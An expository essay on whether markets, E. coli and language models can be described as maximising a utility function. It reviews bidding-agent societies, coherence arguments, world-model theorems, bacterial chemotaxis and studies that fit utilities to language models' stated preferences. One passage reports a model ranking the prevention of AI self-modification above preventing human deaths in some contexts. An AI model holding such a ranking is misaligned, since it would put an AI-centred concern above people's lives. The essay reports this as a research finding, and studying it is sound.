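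Suppose one agent opens a door. A second agent can then walk through it for a reward of 10, or a third can turn back for a reward of 4. Ignoring discounting, the walker bids 10 and pays 4, but the opener receives 10. The walker could bid 1,000 and still pay only 4, and the opener would then value opening the door at 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and they prevent it in equilibrium by giving every agent a clone. The walker's clone also bids 10, so the walker pays the same amount that the opener receives.

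Clones also provide competition. Without them, an agent whose action is worth 1 might bid 100 while an agent whose action is worth 2 bids 0. The first wins and pays the other's bid of 0, while the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the society stays in an equilibrium where the worse action is chosen.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will learn the right bids. In one simulation, the society had 20 steps to reach the end of a corridor, where the only reward was. Societies without clones failed to find the best policy. Some with clones still had bubbles, because bids were partly random and an agent's bid could differ from its clone's. The society that learned fastest had clones and a rule that each winner receives exactly what the next winner pays. In another test, Chang and colleagues moved the reward from one goal to another, and their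 society adapted faster than a single learner with the same pre-trained skills.

These agents don't need contracts with one another because they have no conflicting tastes to reconcile. They want only money, all of which ultimately comes from a single reward that the designer chose. The result therefore shows that a market can act as one maximiser, but not that traders with goals of their own would form one.

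In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace this line of research to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and propose a version in which agents can't bid more than they own. Agents grow richer when their actions lead to reward, so the distribution of wealth stores what the market has learned, as it does among Kelly bettors. They also propose a "wide" market, in which agents buy and transform separate goods instead of taking turns to control everything. They assume a procedure that finds equilibrium prices for this market, though they note that computing such prices is often intractable.

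Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that a designer could also replace the single reward with a group of consumers who bid for the outcomes they want. This might help a system learn from people who disagree, but what the market optimized for would again depend on how much money each consumer had.

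## Whether maximising utility can define agency in systems with internal state

Wentworth asked about markets because he wanted to know what agents are. The examples so far create a dilemma for the common view that an agent is a system that maximises utility. Many systems with an internal state have no utility function if utility depends only on visible outcomes, such as the total shares a market holds, but every system has one if utility can depend on the system's full history.

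### A utility function for everything

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI alignment, illustrates the second half of the dilemma with a robot that only twitches. Let a history h record everything a system observes and does. The proof takes two lines:

1. Define U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that the system would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.
2. Whatever the system does gives U = 1, and no history gives more, so the system maximises U.

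The proof works for a stone, a stock market or the shopper who violated the weak axiom of revealed preference. It also works whatever probabilities one attributes to the system, so we can't infer the system's beliefs from the description. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any behaviour is coherent, because a utility function could rank the history that happened above all others. Even someone who pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A might prefer histories that contain round trips. If outcomes are histories, an observer can never show that a system has lost anything it values.

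AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that others had noticed this before Shah. Shah used it against the claim that coherence theorems alone show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. One reply in an online discussion was that evolution and AI training penalise anything that wastes energy going round in circles. That seems right, but it is a claim about what they select for, and it adds a premise that the theorems don't provide, that results in the world matter.

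### What would make the description informative

One remedy is to limit what counts as an outcome. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so no utility function over temperature alone fits this behaviour. A function that penalises both distance from 20°C and each switch of the heater can fit it. Similarly, a person who alternates between fish and rice for dinner has no utility function over single dinners, but may have one over pairs of dinners that rewards variety.

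Both cases need only one extra variable. For a market, adding the distribution of wealth removes the contradictions but still leaves many allocations unranked. The theory does not determine how many variables an observer may add before the description becomes empty, so a limit on outcomes needs a separate justification.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. For a robot that only twitches, one program just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and picks the action that best achieves the consequences of twitching. The second program is longer and makes the same predictions, so the robot isn't goal-directed. The choice of programming language can change the difference in length by at most a fixed amount,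 though this could matter when the two programs have similar lengths.

The post also has a version that depends on the observer, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as having goals is your best way to predict it. Shah replied that this is too broad, since many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. This is a good objection to using this version to argue that a system is dangerous. It is weaker against the version about program length, because a laptop owner's ignorance doesn't change which program is shortest.

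By this standard, a person running for a train is clearly goal-directed, because "she wants to catch the train" is much shorter than a description of her nerves and muscles. But the shortest description of the market of two share traders probably consists of one utility function for each trader, a rule for trading and the current division of wealth, with no utility function for the market as a whole.

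Prediction in new circumstances is a stricter test. If someone closes the road to the station, the person will probably take another route, as her goal implies. If someone opens a window, a thermostat will run the heater for longer, as a system that wanted 20°C would. But if an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to a cooler, it will keep cooling a cold room, whereas a system that wanted 20°C and understood its situation would stop. The thermostat's utility function therefore predicts its behaviour only while the wiring stays the same.

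A market's utility function has similar limits. It may predict responses to small offers, but a gift between traders or a new tax can change it. In the online discussion of Shah's argument, one participant imagined a classroom stock market with play money, where the students only want prices to match their favourite numbers. Outsiders could easily profit from it. Another participant replied that those students would soon run out of money, leaving people who trade consistently to set the prices. This is plausible if nobody tops up the students' accounts. But the reply is a prediction about how the distribution of wealth will change, and the remaining traders may still have tastes that don't add up to one utility function.

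### Comparing agents with devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and facts about how the thing is made. The intentional stance treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns these stances into statistical hypotheses. Newton's laws are a simpler explanation of a falling stone than a desire to reach the ground, which would leave the stone's parabolic path unexplained. For the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a simpler description than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that makes up the part that suggests moves. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

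In Orseau and colleagues' definitions, a device is a rule that gives the probability of each output from past inputs and outputs. An agent has a utility function and, at each step, chooses one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε. The observer starts by giving agents and devices equal probability, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was at the start. M_device is the same average for devices.

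Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it. Their formulas give these results for two simple paths, if every value of ε is equally likely at first and each balloon has one best move at every step:

| Path | M_agent | M_device | Probability of an agent |
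|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps straight towards the red balloon, with the others in the opposite direction | 1 in 44 | 1 in 286 | 87% |
| One lap of 20 steps around the walls, with half the steps best for each balloon | 1 in 229 billion | 1 in 384 million | 0.2% |

The first result depends on the observer knowing that there are only four possible goals. If there were a thousand equally likely goals and only one were straight ahead, the probability that the system is an agent would fall to about 2.5%.

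Orseau and colleagues also consider more general hypotheses and treat shorter programs as more likely. If the observer ignores computing time, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a program of fixed length. If the observer penalises computing time for devices but not the time agents take to find their best actions, almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising the length of a utility function twice as heavily. The triviality problem therefore recurs, because the classification depends on how heavily the observer chooses to penalise each kind of description.

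An agent in this framework may occasionally switch goals. A market whose utility function changed only after rare transfers of wealth might therefore count as an agent. If its utility function changed with every large trade, the added complexity of describing all the switches would soon outweigh the benefit.

### Reading beliefs from an internal state

Orseau and colleagues look only at inputs and outputs, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also considers only externally visible behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start instead with the system's internal states. Their interpretation map assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the states of an outside world. When a signal changes the internal state, the assigned probabilities must change as Bayes' rule requires.

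Suppose a machine watches a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, each with equal probability at first. Its internal state is a counter, k, which records the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so one can interpret k as

P(coin favours heads) = 2ᵏ / (1 + 2ᵏ)

When k rises from 1 to 2, this probability rises from 67% to 80%, as Bayes' rule requires. If the counter couldn't go above 3, the interpretation would fail, because another head at 3 would leave the probability at 89% when Bayes' rule requires 94%.

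For a system to have a goal as well, its actions must be the best ones for some decision problem, given these beliefs. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision maker receives signals about a hidden state and collects rewards that depend on that state and its own actions. If the machine guesses "favours heads" when k is positive and "favours tails" when k is negative, it solves a POMDP that rewards correct guesses.

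But the same machine also solves the problem for a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 4, but the right guesses are the same as before. The internal state therefore limits which beliefs we can attribute to the machine, but doesn't determine them.

A market of Kelly bettors fits this definition well, because its distribution of wealth changes as a Bayesian's beliefs would. If we treat the price as a forecast and score it by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, the best forecast is the market's own probability, which is the price. The market therefore solves a forecasting problem, even though its traders only want money. This interpretation fails whenever the market stops updating like a Bayesian, for example when one trader gives money to another.

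Researchers disagree about how much such interpretations tell us. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator's actions aren't random. Its "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove more broadly that whenever a system succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They accept that the observer imposes this model from outside and that it may be trivial. An observer can therefore interpret a thermostat as having beliefs, but the same might be true of a device that we wouldn't ordinarily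 say knows anything.

### When competence requires a world-model

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by comparing an agent with its actual environment. They make three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and the agent has at least two possible actions. It can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states never change.
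- An observer can give the agent any goal from a large set. A goal may require reaching a state now, next or eventually, or completing a sequence of such steps, or completing any one of several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The paper doesn't assume that the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, or anything about how the agent works inside. It shows that an observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and seeing what it does.

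Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens on 30% of pushes and then closes again. An observer lets the robot choose between two goals for its next ten pushes. One goal is to turn left first and then have the door open at most r times. The other is to turn right first and then have it open more than r times.

| r | Chance that the door opens at most r times | Chance that it opens more than r times | Best first move |
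|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at r = 3, so the observer estimates that the door opens in 3 out of 10 tries. If δ is 0.5, the robot might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes would narrow this range. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate's error is at most

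√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. Even if δ is 0.9, meaning the agent may be only a tenth as successful as possible, the error is at most about 0.02 at depth 10,001. But the agent needn't know much about rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the limit on the error at depth 101 is nearly five times P.

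Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot that has to open a door on its next move only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

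*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. If δ were 0.5 or higher, an agent could toss a coin between left and right, achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed, because choosing between two sequences at a time is enough.

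The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the environment's true state, provided that the goals refer to that state. This is odd, because the agent may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes also notes that, because there is no deadline, an agent can move at random after its first move and still do as well as possible on the goals in the proof, so only the first choice requires knowledge. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

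The result is still much more informative than a representation theorem. Such a theorem lets us assign a utility function and beliefs even to a system that acts at random, but those beliefs needn't resemble the world. The result shows that an agent that succeeds at many long tasks must encode the real probabilities, because otherwise it would fail at some of them.

### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to markets

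The extraction method depends on giving an agent one goal after another, which nobody can do to a market because its behaviour comes from whatever its traders want. The designed societies of bidding agents in the previous section come closer, since a designer can change their reward. But those societies had to learn again after the reward moved, and the theorem concerns an agent that can already respond to each new goal.

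The nearest equivalent is to offer the market bets. Someone could sell one claim that pays a coin if the door opens at most r times in ten pushes, and another that pays a coin if it opens more often. As r rises, the first claim should become more expensive than the second at the market's median estimate. This might work well for a door that nobody's wealth depends on. But the prices of bets on a recession would also reflect how much people need the money in each outcome, so the first claim could become more expensive at a point other than the median estimate.

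Even when the bets reveal a belief, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the belief is accurate. That guarantee depends on the agent succeeding at many different tasks, and a market has no comparable record of achieving goals that an observer chose. Markets also violate the theorem's assumptions about the environment. Economies can't return to every earlier state, because people can't uninvent a technology. The chances of a boom or a slump don't stay fixed for decades either.

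### Separating goals from mistakes

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older problems. Planning means working out what to do, given the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's goal, given the environment and the agent's behaviour. Their theorem uses the goal and the behaviour to work out the environment. In Wentworth's question, only the market's behaviour is known, and both its utility function and its world-model have to be worked out.

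Inferring a goal is difficult even when the agent makes no mistakes. If a commuter always takes the left-hand street, she may like the bakery on it or just want the shortest route. To tell which, an observer would have to see what she does when the bakery moves. Richens and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by knowing its best behaviour in several environments.

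If the agent may also make mistakes, more environments aren't enough. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what an observer can infer about preferences without knowing how rational someone is. One can write a person's behaviour as

behaviour = planner(U)

where the planner is the person's way of turning a utility function U into actions, including any mistakes. Many pairs of planner and utility function produce the same behaviour. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. A third possibility is that the player has no preferences and simply follows a rule that produces those moves.

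Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, although it helped to rule out the twitching robot's utility function. A full description of the player's real planner and utility function U contains enough information to calculate every move. Adding a short instruction to follow those moves and set U to zero turns it into a description of a player without preferences. Replacing U with −U, and the planner with one that pursues the opposite of the utility function it is given, also adds very little to the description. The true explanation therefore need not be simpler than these false ones.

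An observer therefore has to assume something about the mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent sometimes fails to choose a best action, and that when it fails, every other action is equally likely. This works for occasional slips, but an observer using it would interpret a consistent mistake as a goal. If someone always takes the wrong turning at the same junction, for example, the observer may conclude that they want to go where it leads. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's beliefs, even false ones, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to those beliefs, but the observer must still know the agent's goals.

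With people, we can use other evidence. The commuter can tell us that she is lost, and we know from our own experience that people rarely try to lose at chess. The pricing kernel puzzle raises the same problem for markets, where there is less evidence of this kind. Researchers can ask individual traders about their beliefs and goals, but they would still need a theory of how these combine in the price.

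## Testing for a utility function in bacteria and language models

Wentworth's puzzle started with bacteria as well as markets. He told Filan that biologists describe E. coli as gathering information, keeping a model of the world and making decisions. But the equations they use for it describe how quantities of chemicals change over time, and no term in them stands for a goal or a belief. People also readily describe language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, as wanting things. Unlike a bacterium or a market, a language model can answer thousands of questions about which outcomes it prefers, so researchers can fit a utility function to its answers.

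### How E. coli finds sugar

An E. coli cell alternates between runs, in which it swims in a roughly straight line, and tumbles, in which it turns to face a random direction. It can't steer towards sugar, but it tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so runs towards sugar last longer than runs away from it. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

When receptors on the cell's surface bind sugar, they lower the activity of an enzyme called a kinase. An active kinase adds phosphate to a protein that travels to the cell's motors and triggers tumbles, so a rise in sugar quickly reduces tumbling. More slowly, other enzymes attach chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which restores the kinase's usual activity. The number of tags reflects the recent concentration. While sugar is rising, the tags lag behind and the cell keeps swimming. If the concentration stays constant,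 whether high or low, the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling.

A simplified version of this comparison is

tumbling rate = r × (m/c)²

where c is the current concentration, m is the recent concentration that the tags record, and r is the usual rate. Suppose two cells are both at a concentration of 100. One has come from 80 and tumbles at 0.64 times the usual rate. The other has come from 125 and tumbles at 1.56 times the usual rate. An observer who knew only the current concentration couldn't predict which would tumble sooner. But both responses suit a system that seeks sugar, because the first cell is probably heading towards it and the second away from it.

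### How well the cell climbs

*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) derives a limit on how fast a cell can climb a sugar gradient, given how much information about the sugar reaches its swimming behaviour. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell can climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. According to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), a typical cell gets about this much information in a gradient a centimetre long, and climbs at close to the limit.

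By this measure, the cell does nearly as well as possible with the information it has. But the 2024 paper also measured the information in the kinase's activity and found it to be orders of magnitude below the physical limit. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on this work, describes simulations in which an ideal cell that used all the information in the molecules reaching it climbed the gradient a few times faster than a cell with the measured signalling pathway.

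Wasting information isn't necessarily a flaw, though. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) calculates a similarly low efficiency, around 1%, but finds conditions under which a cleaner signal wouldn't help a cell because its climbing speed doesn't depend on noise in its input.

Describing a bacterium as maximising expected sugar adds something to the equations. Researchers can use the description to predict where cells will gather if someone drops in a second sugar cube, even if they know nothing about kinases. It also supplies the goal they need to measure how close a cell comes to the best possible performance.

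The description also predicts that the cell will climb a few times faster than it does, unless one adds limits on signalling taken from the dynamical model. The logarithm of the concentration fits better than the concentration itself, because in the formula above a rise from 10 to 11 has the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100, although the second brings a hundred times as much extra sugar. And the mechanism responds to whatever binds the receptors, so a chemical with no food value would also attract the cell if it bound them equally well.

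Suppose someone suddenly stirs sugar evenly into the water. No direction is now better than any other, but the cell will tumble less for a while, as it does when swimming towards sugar. We can still describe the cell as having a goal if we say it mistakenly believes it is swimming towards sugar, but we need the equations to predict that it will make this mistake and roughly how long the mistake will last.

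### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the idea of a utility function to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they presented each pair in both orders. They usually repeated each prompt ten times.

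The answers weren't perfectly consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model. It treats an outcome's utility as varying from one question to the next around an average μ, with a spread of σ. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, each with a spread of 0.5. The model should choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C about 96% of the time. If it chose A over C only 60% of the time, no averages and spreads could fit all three figures. The fit can therefore fail, and researchers can test it on pairs that they left out when estimating the utilities.

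Larger models had more consistent preferences. Their fitted utilities predicted left-out choices more accurately, and the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. The utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

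The contents of the utilities attracted more attention. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved there. In the curves for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one life in Japan appeared to be worth roughly ten in the United States. Such ratios can make modest differences in utility look dramatic. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so halving the gap between their b's would reduce a rate of 10 to about 3.

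GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that can lead Jackson and Yariv's groups to abandon their own plans.

### Harder tests of consistency

A low rate of preference cycles among random outcomes is limited evidence of a utility function. Most random outcomes differ greatly in value, so a system can rank a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid strike consistently without precise preferences. Revealed preference tests on national data are similarly easy to pass when budget lines rarely cross.

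Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore compared outcomes that were close together. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, each version strengthening whatever made the outcome attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved A over B, so strengthening an outcome in this way should never make the model less likely to choose it.

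On average, only 59.5% of the ladders' comparisons passed this test. But when Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore prefer an improved A to A, and A to B, but B to the improved A.

Nor did the pass rate rise steadily with size among three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

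| Version | Passes without reasoning first | Passes with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, and a simple statistical model that used a version's place on the ladder accurately predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Ajayi and colleagues had the models give their most probable answers, so random variation probably explains few of the dips. Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues if larger models get better at coarse rankings but not necessarily at fine ones. Mazeika and colleagues also included much weaker models, which left more room for improvement.

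### Indifference, wording and context

GPT-4o sometimes chose the same letter when the order of two options was reversed. Offered $3,000 or a car, it chose "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the car over $1,000 and consistently chose $10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference this way when they have to choose, and counted such answers as a 50-50 split. This improved the utility function's fit for many models.

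But a fixed letter could also mean that the model's preferences have a gap. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference, as with the pizza and the free drink. If the model were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should consistently take $3,100 over the car. If it kept answering "A" across a wide range of amounts, it would be treating the options as unranked, and the 50-50 rule would hide this.

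In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave a model the option to express indifference, and the ranking of lives by country largely disappeared. This neutral option may hide real preferences if companies train models to deny them, but a forced choice can make a slight tendency look like a firm value. Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted five models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries' populations.

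Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects by translating their questions into seven languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels and placing the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, but none of the changes gave the model a different task.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

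The 2.47 ratio compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, so estimation error would produce some gap even if context had no effect. The typical difference between two contexts was 1.55 times. In a related test, which asked one model to rank countries, context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons and rewording in 10%. Some of the changes would matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

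People's choices depend on context too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when cues suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. A utility function can still describe these choices if "premium, as a treat" and "premium, as a normal purchase" count as different outcomes. The same step removed the traveller's path dependence. But each added distinction makes choices in one context less useful for predicting choices in another. The paper leaves open whether context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user wants.

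### Whether the answers predict actions

A utility function fitted to a model's answers about imaginary outcomes might not influence anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The models had to do more than choose between "A" and "B", but they were still answering questions about preferences.

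Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for effects on work. They fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted an average of 94.4% of left-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what had been on offer:

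| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" instead of "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since asking them to try hard improved it, but offering a preferred outcome had no detectable effect. They may not have treated the sponsor's offer as real. That explanation is less convincing because they wrote worse entries when told that winning would fund something harmful. But training against helping with harm could produce that effect without a general utility function.

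Some other behaviour follows the answers more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with their play in strategic games. Models appeared to give more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment when asked directly than when playing the games. The fitted utilities therefore seem to predict judgements and advice better than effort or strategy.

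### One network, several rankings

Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same network weights can therefore produce very different rankings. The original claim could still hold for the default assistant, but the utility function would then describe that role rather than the whole network.

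Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, examined what the roles played by two language models have in common inside the networks. They had the models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal signals, to predict the utilities. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities. The probe's pattern also affected the model's choices. When the researchers added it to the signals for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they did the reverse.

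Gilg and colleagues had trained this probe on the default assistant. When they gave the model an evil role, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe had only recorded what the assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated negatively with the evil role's utilities. Instead they correlated at +0.243. That is weak, but it suggests that the roles partly share a way of representing "good by my standards" while differing about what is good. They also looked for a set of preferences that persisted across roles and found no clear evidence of one, so their results don't clearly support the view, popular among some AI researchers, that every role is a mask on one underlying agent.

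### What the internal state changes

In E. coli, the relevant internal state is mainly the tags on the receptors. Changing them changes when the cell tumbles, but its responses still fit the single goal of increasing the logarithm of concentration. The tags work like a belief about which way the cell is heading. A utility function that takes them into account still describes the cell after ordinary changes of state. It would fail if the enzymes that update the tags were damaged, because a cell whose tags stopped changing could no longer compare the present with the past.

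A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so only the text so far and the internal signals it produces can change. Some of these changes work like changes of belief, such as learning a new fact about an outcome. A change of role instead alters how the model ranks outcomes, as a transfer of wealth does in a market. The default assistant's broad ranking stays the same under rewording and even a change of task, though the exact trade-offs shift, and a new role can replace the ranking entirely.

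The most informative experiments on E. coli would separate the goal from the mechanism. Researchers could let cells evolve for many generations in water where their usual response leads them away from food. If their descendants evolved a different response that led them to food, "it seeks food" would be a good description of what evolution selects for. The equations would still predict what any one cell does next better than that description would.

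Researchers could fit a language model's utilities in one context and use them, without adjustment, to predict its choices, refusals and effort in others. The utilities should predict these better than a simpler rule, such as that the model gives whatever answer its training rewarded. Researchers could also use Gilg and colleagues' method to raise the internal value of an outcome, then offer that outcome as a prize in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition. If the model then wrote better essays to win it, the fitted utility would be part of what drives its behaviour. If only its stated choices changed, the utility function would mainly describe how the model answers questions about preferences.
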